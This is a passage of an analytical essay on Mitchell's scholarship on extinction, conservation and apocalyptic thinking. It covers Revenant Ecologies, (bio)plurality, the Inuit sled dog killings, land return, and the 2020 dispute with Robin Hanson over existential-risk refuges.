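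Theriault and Mitchell apply the same question to market-based conservation. In an offsetting scheme, a company that damages nature in one place pays to protect it in another. They argue that such schemes let the global North keep degrading its surroundings, while people and animals elsewhere end up in sacrifice zones or behind the boundaries of a reserve. A total showing no net loss of biodiversity would not show this transfer.

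Theriault and Mitchell are not entirely fair to Wallace-Wells, because their criticism fits the ending of his article better than the article as a whole. He describes kidney disease in El Salvador's sugarcane region, likely caused by heat and dehydration, and mentions historians who trace economic growth to "fossil capitalism". Theriault and Mitchell add that they are not asking anyone to disregard dire warnings about mass extinction, so their objection is to what such warnings leave out.

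Asking "by whom" was a reversal for Mitchell, because neither the concept of mundicide nor the 2016 manifesto had depended on identifying a guilty party. By 2020 Mitchell was asking much the same question as the manifesto's critics, but gave colonialism at least as much weight as capitalism in answering it.

### "Revenant Ecologies"

Mitchell had earlier announced the next book as *Bio-plurality: Indigenous resurgence against global extinction*. That title suggests that the book began in the collaborations with Indigenous researchers and that its central concept came early. The book was published in 2023 as *Revenant Ecologies: Defying the Violence of Extinction and Conservation* (a revenant is someone who comes back, usually from the dead). By then its scope had widened. Mitchell also drew on Black, queer and disabled thinkers and, as Duffy (2024) notes in *Book review*, wrote explicitly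 as an autistic scholar.

The opening chapter takes the old argument that extinction is not death on a larger scale and makes it political. Fibisan (2024), in a review for *Green Letters*, explains that Mitchell objects to seeing extinction as "megadeath" because this treats it as something that happens to beings rather than something others do to them. Later chapters describe these acts, from colonial extraction to the spread of invasive species.

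According to the publisher's summary of *Revenant Ecologies*, conservation efforts to manage species and biodiversity both ignore and magnify structural violence. Conservationists do this partly by ranking animals. Fibisan reports Mitchell's view that they favour charismatic or profitable ones and ask what nature can do for humans, meaning only certain humans. Duffy highlights what Mitchell calls environmental ableism, a way of thinking that directs pollution towards people whose bodies others already regard as damaged.

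Money may also influence conservation groups. In 2024 the *Green Dreamer* podcast interviewed Mitchell for an episode on why the heads of companies like Shell have been major patrons of the largest of these groups. John Loudon, a former head of Shell, became international president of WWF in 1976. Such links give an organisation a reason to prefer remedies, such as offsets, that do not restrict the oil business, though they do not show that any particular reserve does harm.

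Duffy thinks *Revenant Ecologies* contains one of the clearest critiques of *Half-Earth* (2016), in which the biologist Edward O. Wilson proposed setting aside half the planet for nature. Wilson relied on an ecological pattern in which the number of species S in an area A grows roughly as S = cA^z, where c is a constant and z is often about 0.25. With that value of z, keeping half the area would keep about 84% of the species (0.5^0.25 ≈ 0.84). The formula does not account for the people who live in the protected half. Mitchell complains that Wilson treats the knowledge of Indigenous and other non-Western communities as myth and, in Duffy's account, that *Half-Earth* presents these communities as backward or hostile to nature.

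Wilson wrote that his plan would not require any change in who owned the land, but that is little reassurance to people who have lived somewhere for centuries without legal title. Duffy sees the same logic in parts of "30x30", the target of protecting 30% of land and sea by 2030, which governments adopted in 2022. That criticism needs qualifying, because the text of the target recognises Indigenous territories "where applicable" and calls for respect for Indigenous rights. The protection this wording provides will depend on the governments that apply it.

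### (Bio)plurality and a decision about a place

Mitchell had argued since "Beyond Biodiversity and Species" that counting species misses much of what extinction destroys. The proposed replacement for "biodiversity", (bio)plurality, directs attention to unique, irreplaceable worlds and relations, and to the conditions in which different forms of life make one another what they are. Biodiversity also concerns difference, but measuring it requires putting different things on one scale, which allows them to be exchanged.

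For example, since 2024 most developers in England have had to produce a 10% gain in biodiversity, measured in units. A habitat's units are its area in hectares multiplied by scores for its distinctiveness, condition and strategic significance. Two hectares of grassland with scores of 4, 2 and 1 are worth 2 × 4 × 2 × 1 = 16 units. A developer who builds on it must end up with at least 17.6 units, some of which can be on land elsewhere.

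Suppose people have gathered a medicinal plant on that grassland for generations. A new meadow 30 miles away might have the same plant, the same insects and a higher score, but those people would have no history with it, and neither would the animals that nested in the old one. A planner who accepted (bio)plurality would have to find out who lives with the place, what they owe to it, and whether those relations could survive a move. If not, a refusal by those people would presumably be final, however many units the developer offered.

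It is much harder to see how the planner would choose between two sites when a town needs houses. Both contain unique relations, as every field does, and a theory that treats all of them as irreplaceable gives no way to rank the sites. The English metric does rank them, though crudely. Mitchell's respect for the laws of particular places suggests letting the people bound to each place decide by their own rules. This works only if such people exist and agree, so it would not help with a mine on the deep seabed.

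### The sled dogs

Mitchell uses qimmit, the sled dogs of the Inuit, to show how a world can be destroyed without the loss of a species. From the 1950s to the 1970s, while the Canadian government was drawing Inuit families into permanent settlements, police and other officials shot large numbers of the dogs, often because the dogs were running loose. Without a dog team, a family could not easily hunt in winter or return to its old camps.

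The killing did not endanger dogs as a species, so biodiversity monitoring would not have recorded a loss. As Duffy explains, Mitchell holds that it also destroyed the kinship between Inuit and qimmit, and with it Inuit ways of living, and that neither "genocide" nor "ecocide" describes this loss. The UN's Genocide Convention protects human groups and requires an intent to destroy them. Advocates of the term "ecocide" usually define it as severe damage to the environment, and the deaths of a few thousand dogs would be unlikely to qualify. Mitchell therefore wants to judge such killings by the norms of the people and animals concerned. The book takes a similar approach to the ties between Native Hawaiians and sharks, some of which Hawaiian families regard as ancestors.

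The dispute over the dogs also shows why the idea of structural violence is useful. In 2006 Canada's federal police reported finding no organised plan to kill the dogs. An Inuit-led inquiry, the Qikiqtani Truth Commission, concluded in 2010 that the deaths followed from policies officials had imposed without consulting Inuit. Both findings can be true, and on Mitchell's account the harm would be just as serious without a plan.

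By the 1970s few pure-bred dogs remained, and breeders began raising them in kennels to save the breed. For Mitchell, the important question would be whether Inuit families were travelling with dogs again, not how many dogs were in kennels. In 2001 Inuit in northern Quebec started an annual race, Ivakkak, to revive dog-team driving. This looks like a case of what Mitchell calls "revenance", the return of forms of life that others have silenced or eliminated. Duffy stresses that Mitchell does not mean going back to an earlier time, as some restoration projects try to do. The race brings the dogs back into a society that also has snowmobiles.

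### Whether the proposals would work

Mitchell's most concrete proposal is land return. ISRF's 2024 notice for the online launch of *Revenant Ecologies* describes a global process of land return, along with direct action against structural violence. The book also challenges how people talk about "human extinction".

Land return has already happened on a small scale. In 1908 the United States took part of the Flathead Reservation in Montana for a bison reserve, without the consent of the tribes who lived there. Congress returned the land, about 18,800 acres, to the Confederated Salish and Kootenai Tribes in 2020, and the tribes now look after a herd that descends partly from animals their people had saved. But this was an easy case, because the federal government owned the land and there was one clear claimant. Most land has private owners, and some has several Indigenous claimants.

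Indigenous control also appears compatible with conventional conservation. Schuster and colleagues (2019) compared thousands of areas in Australia, Brazil and Canada and found that Indigenous-managed lands had at least as many vertebrate species as protected areas. This does not prove that returning land would bring species back, since many of these lands are remote and were never cleared. Mitchell distrusts species counts of this kind, but they are probably necessary for persuading governments.

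Reviewers were enthusiastic. Duffy called the book "by far one of the best books I have read on conservation" and suitable for newcomers as well as specialists. Fibisan found it accessible and clear, but thought that a deeper treatment of the body and of the more-than-human would have strengthened the bonds on which (bio)plurality depends. This criticism is substantive, because a planner cannot protect a relation without some idea of what it consists of and when it has ended. The publisher also quotes two other reviews. Whitmarsh's 2024 review for H-Net calls the book "crucial" for anyone working in extinction studies, and a review in the *Ancillary Review of Books* credits it with a novel, close reading of how Western conservation reproduces colonial violence.

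Neither Duffy nor Fibisan asks what the argument implies for successful conservation, of which the mountain gorilla is a difficult example. In 1991 Uganda evicted the Batwa, who had been hunter-gatherers, from forests it had made into national parks, and most received no land in return. The region's gorillas, which also live in Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, increased from about 680 in 2008 to more than 1,000 a decade later. On Mitchell's account, the eviction destroyed a world to save a species, and the rise in numbers does not make up for that loss. But the gorillas also have a world, which might have disappeared without guards and vets.

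This does not show that the eviction was necessary. The people who knew the forest best could have been hired for most of the work that helped the gorillas, such as removing snares and treating injured animals. If so, Mitchell can accept the patrols and veterinary care but reject the eviction. A harder case would be a forest where the people with the strongest claim to the land decided to hunt there or clear it, and a species died out as a result. Mitchell would then have to say whether the community's authority or the animals' survival comes first, and (bio)plurality, which values both as parts of one world, does not settle the question.

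## The dispute over human extinction and "the end of the world", 2020 to 2026

Most of Mitchell's early work on extinction concerned other species. The 2016 article on IR drew on research into existential risk without criticising it. Researchers in that field study how an asteroid, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might kill everyone or end civilisation for good, and how to prevent it. By 2020 Mitchell had come to think that their writing contributed to the problem.

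### "Worlding beyond 'the' 'end' of 'the world'"

Mitchell wrote the 2020 article of this name with Aadita Chaudhury, a scholar of science and technology. Its subtitle contrasts "white apocalyptic visions" with "BIPOC futurisms", the traditions of art and thought in which Black, Indigenous and other people of colour imagine their own futures. The quotation marks in the title express much of the argument by questioning the assumptions that there is only one world and that nobody has been through the end of one before.

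Mitchell and Chaudhury think the world that is supposed to be ending is mostly that of prosperous people in the global North, which writers on catastrophe mistake for the world of humanity. Davidson (2024), in *The Apocalypse from Below*, describes this as a charge of false universalism, meaning that talk of a shared end hides the fact that the fears belong to a particular group, and sidelines environmentalists from the global South.

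This does not fit the survey evidence well as a claim about who is afraid. Hickman and colleagues (2021) asked 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change. About three quarters of those in India and the Philippines agreed that "humanity is doomed", compared with about half in Britain and the United States. Mitchell and Chaudhury could answer that they are criticising books and papers written by a much narrower group than the people who worry.

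Mitchell and Chaudhury argue that many of these authors treat present Western society as humanity's peak, so that recovering from a catastrophe means returning to it. Some fear "de-volution" from that peak. Other peoples then appear in these accounts as threats to the recovery or as tools for it.

The point about ranking has some force against the standard definition of existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did most to establish the term, gives a collapse from which civilisation never recovers as one example of lost potential. If a few million people survived and their descendants lived by foraging for the next hundred thousand years, that would count as an existential catastrophe. The definition therefore assumes that industrial society is preferable, which needs an argument. There are good reasons to prefer it that have nothing to do with race. In the foraging societies that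 anthropologists have studied, about four in ten children died before fifteen, and vaccines have to be made in factories.

Mitchell and Chaudhury also reply that many peoples have already lived through the end of a world. By one estimate, about 90% of the Indigenous population of the Americas died in the century or so after 1492. In Waubgeshig Rice's novel *Moon of the Crusted Snow* (2018), the power fails in an Anishinaabe community in northern Ontario. An elder remarks that their world ended long ago, when the settlers came, and that they are still here.

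This is a good answer to predictions of collapse, because people who have rebuilt their lives under occupation know things that people at a think tank do not. It does not work for extinction, which leaves nobody to learn from it. Mitchell, who argued in 2016 that no number of deaths amounts to an extinction, ought to accept this difference.

Finally, the article presents BIPOC futurisms as other ways to think about what comes next. One example is Afrofuturism, including the work of the jazz musician Sun Ra, who imagined Black freedom on other planets. These traditions do not all imagine the same future, and in many of them the past remains active in the present.

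People often propose settling other planets to protect humanity from extinction. In *Dukarr lakarama* (2020), Mitchell and a group of Yolŋu and non-Indigenous co-authors responded to this idea using the law of the Yolŋu, an Aboriginal people of northern Australia. Under that law, the sky is inhabited Country to which people have duties, so nobody may claim it as empty. Wilfrid Laurier University lists Indigenous outer space law among Mitchell's subjects. Yolŋu opinion varies, however. In 2022, NASA launched three rockets from land that a Yolŋu corporation had leased to a launch company.

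### The hunter-gatherers in the refuge

The most disputed passage of the 2020 article concerns the American economist Robin Hanson. In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Hanson considered how humanity might recover from a disaster that left very few people alive. He suggested that a hundred survivors could not run an industrial economy, and perhaps not even a farming one. They might have to hunt and gather at first, farm once there were enough of them, and return to industry much later.

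Hanson therefore suggested that planners could "stock a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers" and their tools. These people would need to be "disciplined enough to wait peacefully" until it was time to come out. He added that people could perhaps rotate between the refuge and a well-protected region where they lived simply and kept their skills fresh. He also proposed testing refuges by isolating people near them for long periods.

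Mitchell and Chaudhury wrote that Hanson "quite literally suggests" imprisoning and enslaving living BIPOC people "in order to enable the future re-generation of whiteness". Hanson replied on his blog that he had meant hiring people, that he would pay whatever it took to gain their consent, and that he did not much care what race they were. He wrote that if a hiker proposed taking an experienced hunter-gatherer along as a guide, listeners would not assume the hiker planned to enslave the guide. He also asked how repopulating the world with people of colour could promote whiteness.

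Hanson's wording does not support "quite literally". His passage mentions neither force nor race. "Disciplined" most naturally describes people with self-control, and it does not imply punishment by others. The rotation also fits badly with imprisonment, because people would leave at the end of their shift. In the extract that Hanson reproduces, Mitchell and Chaudhury stop quoting just before the sentence about rotation.

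But the passage does not mention hiring either, and pay and consent appear only in Hanson's reply. People usually stock a refuge with supplies, and his sentence lists the foragers alongside their tools. The sentence about rotation would have helped his critics as well as him, because a protected region where other people live simply to keep their skills fresh for someone else's plan sounds rather like a reserve. Hanson does not ask in the passage what the foragers want. Mitchell and Chaudhury also accuse him of "instrumentalization", which is a fair word for it.

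Their refusal to presume a fair contract also has some historical basis. In 1897 the explorer Robert Peary persuaded six Inuit from Greenland to come to New York, where the American Museum of Natural History lodged them in its basement and scientists studied them. Four died within a year. They had agreed to the journey but could hardly have known what it would involve. Also, Hanson's guide goes home after the hike, whereas a forager in a refuge might lose everyone left outside. But the forager would be among the few people to survive, a chance most owners of private bunkers do not offer strangers.

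Hanson takes "whiteness" to mean ancestry, while Mitchell and Chaudhury seem to mean a social order with European-style industrial society at the top, which survivors could rebuild whatever their ancestry. By that definition, people of colour could restore whiteness. Calling this order "whiteness" reminds readers how industrial society spread, but it also accuses Hanson of a racial motive, for which his text gives no evidence.

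Mitchell's earlier work suggests a better objection. "Only human?" argues that a farmer is a farmer through relations with particular land. Foraging is at least as local. A Hadza hunter from Tanzania knows the plants, animals and water of one region, and much of that knowledge would be useless outside a bunker in Norway. If Hanson is right that such people could restart humanity, the obvious precaution is to make sure existing foragers keep their land, which is close to what Mitchell wants for other reasons.

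### Who gains if humanity survives

Preventing human extinction protects people of every race, an objection the 2020 article cannot easily answer. Most people alive today are not white, and the United Nations projects that more than a third of the people alive in 2100 will live in Africa. A pandemic that killed everyone would mostly kill the people whom Mitchell and Chaudhury think the literature neglects, and prevent all their future descendants from existing. Mitchell's own premise that destroying any people's world is a grave harm strengthens the objection, because human extinction would destroy all these worlds at once, including every Indigenous world that has survived colonisation.

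The best reply is that humanity could survive in ways that are far worse for some people than for others. If a few thousand rich people, nearly all of them white, survived a catastrophe in private bunkers, the species would continue, but almost everyone else's world would be gone. Governments might also avert the worst climate change and still leave much of the global South in ruins. Even spending money on remote risks leaves less for people who are poor now, and they seldom make that choice. So the people a plan affects should have a say in it.

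This reply deserves to be taken seriously, but it concerns the means of preventing extinction, and those who make it grant that people should prevent it. It is also stronger against bunkers, whose owners choose who lives, than against finding asteroids early enough to deflect them, which protects Nairobi as well as New York.

### Apocalypse from above and from below

The article has had readers well outside IR. A commenter on Hanson's post recalls that American college debaters relied on it heavily when their topic was space colonisation. Among scholars, Davidson groups Mitchell and Chaudhury with the green thinkers who argue that apocalyptic thinking produces authoritarian and discriminatory responses. He accepts the danger but wants to keep the idea of the end of the world.

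Davidson judges apocalyptic movements as just war theory judges wars, by their causes, conduct and consequences. If a movement's goal is indefensible, as the Nazis' was, nothing else about it matters. Otherwise he puts most weight on the cause, particularly on who is speaking. When oppressed people announce the end of the world, they can clarify their own position and open up new possibilities. He calls this an apocalypse "from below" and denies that the powerful can achieve the same thing from above.

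He and Mitchell are closer than this suggests. Most of the writers Mitchell and Chaudhury attack would count as speaking from above, and many of the futurisms the two recommend look forward to the end of the present order. But both approaches have the same gap, because readers can infer something from a speaker's position about how they will use a warning, but very little about whether it is true. This applies to a wealthy economist's estimate of the chance of nuclear war as much as to an oppressed movement's prophecy.

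Chipato and Chandler (2023), in *After the end of the world?*, think work like Mitchell's is not radical enough. They cite the 2020 article in a note as one example of a politics of many worlds, then criticise that whole strand of decolonial thought without discussing the article. Writers in this strand place the catastrophe in the past and look for the future in the ways oppressed peoples have found to live on. Chipato and Chandler object that if living on is all there is to do, the present becomes permanent. They also think these writers risk treating certain peoples as saviours and ignoring how far colonialism has degraded their lives. They point out that Marx did not romanticise working-class culture, because he wanted to abolish the conditions that produced it. Their alternative, the "Black Horizon", is to take apart the present antiblack world before imagining another.

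Chandler had already attacked the "Planet Politics" manifesto, which Mitchell co-wrote. In the 2023 article, it is an example of a different strand, whose members hope to govern the planet better by taking nonhumans into account, so Mitchell's work appears in both camps that Chipato and Chandler reject. They also quote Delf Rothe, who complained in 2019 that approaches like the manifesto's valued Indigenous knowledge only to the extent that white people could use it to survive. In 2020, Mitchell and Chaudhury made nearly the same complaint about Hanson.

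Mitchell's call for land return would take property from its current holders, so the charge of leaving the present intact does not apply to it. The charge is more plausible against the futurisms, if they remain in novels and music. Even then, the Black Horizon is hardly more practical, because it deliberately leaves open what anyone should build.

Activists have found the article more useful. Rodriguez Acha's *Is The World Ending?* (April 2026) draws on interviews with queer climate activists from Kenya, Mexico and Brazil, and lists the article among its key sources. The interviewees expected great harm but did not think the future was settled. Rodriguez Acha concludes that stories of apocalypse excuse people from acting because they present the future as predetermined. Some of these stories do, but most researchers on existential risk write about such dangers because they think people can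 reduce them.

### Emergency, disability and "anti-oppressive futures"

*Revenant Ecologies* applies the argument to conservation, and the publisher's summary presents the book's challenge to talk of "human extinction" as one way of changing global politics. Duffy reports Mitchell's view that apocalyptic visions of the environment are imbued with whiteness, Eurocentrism and ableism, and so can lead to futures that entrench existing power. Emergency thinking is part of the danger because, if time is running out, it becomes easier to justify moving people off their land and harder for them to object.

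That danger is real, though people with little power also appeal to urgency. Small island states took up the slogan "1.5 to stay alive" in 2009 while pressing larger countries for a lower limit on global warming. By Davidson's test this was an apocalypse from below, and the islands had good reason to set a deadline.

Fibisan describes the book's last two chapters as moving from apocalyptic conservation to BIPOC literature. Mitchell writes "stories/theories" with a slash to stop readers from treating Indigenous and other knowledge as mere storytelling. Fibisan also reads Mitchell as worrying that Western-style conservation favours sameness and implies the survival of "perfect" plants, animals and even humans, who might cope better with a harsh future.

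This worry raises the subject of eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. Wilfrid Laurier University includes eugenics and ableism among the forms of structural violence that Mitchell now studies in connection with ecological crises. History gives some grounds for that connection. The biologist Julian Huxley helped to found WWF in 1961 while he was president of Britain's Eugenics Society, and he had popularised the word "transhumanism" a few years earlier. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks listed "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children, although he thought the process too slow to matter. These ideas have been associated in the past, but that does not show that a present-day programme to prevent pandemics has anything to do with eugenics.

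Emergency planning offers more direct evidence of ableism. When Covid-19 reached the United States in 2020, Alabama had an old plan for rationing ventilators that would have let doctors refuse them to people with severe intellectual disabilities. The state withdrew it after disability groups complained and federal officials intervened. The planners presumably thought the plan would save as many lives as possible.

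The university says that Mitchell's experience as a disabled scholar and commitment to disability justice inform the research. Disability justice is a movement that disabled activists, many of them queer or people of colour, began in the United States in the 2000s. They argue that ableism must be tackled together with racism and poverty. Mitchell's current projects concern "anti-oppressive futures", in which marginalised groups lead in imagining what comes next. Through these projects, Mitchell tries to change how governments, scientists and popular media talk about the future. Mitchell also studies what disabled people know about living with ecological damage. The university calls this "crip ecological knowledge", using an insult that many disabled activists have reclaimed.

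The university describes the themes of these projects but does not report findings. Mitchell has joined the academic study of apocalypse, and by 2024 was on the editorial board of Apocalyptica, a journal from a research centre in Heidelberg. According to a speaker's note from the Research Center for Material Culture, Mitchell challenges narratives of "the" future, and the quotation marks in the 2020 title serve that purpose.

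Disabled activists' response to power cuts in California in 2019 suggests what crip ecological knowledge might contribute. When a utility cut off electricity to large areas to reduce the risk of wildfires, activists around Oakland organised batteries, generators and places to stay for people who depended on powered medical equipment. They had thought harder than most about living through a power cut, and they planned on the assumption that people would need one another. Hanson's refuge, by contrast, selects people for their skill at surviving without modern society.

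The example also creates a difficulty for the 2020 article. Many disabled people need insulin, ventilators or electric wheelchairs, all of which come from factories, and they would be among the first to die if industrial society collapsed. Anyone whose politics puts them at the centre has strong reasons to prevent such a collapse, and to want industry back quickly if it happened. Mitchell and Chaudhury criticised authors who treat the return to industrial society as the natural goal of recovery, but that goal has little to do with whiteness for someone who relies on a ventilator.
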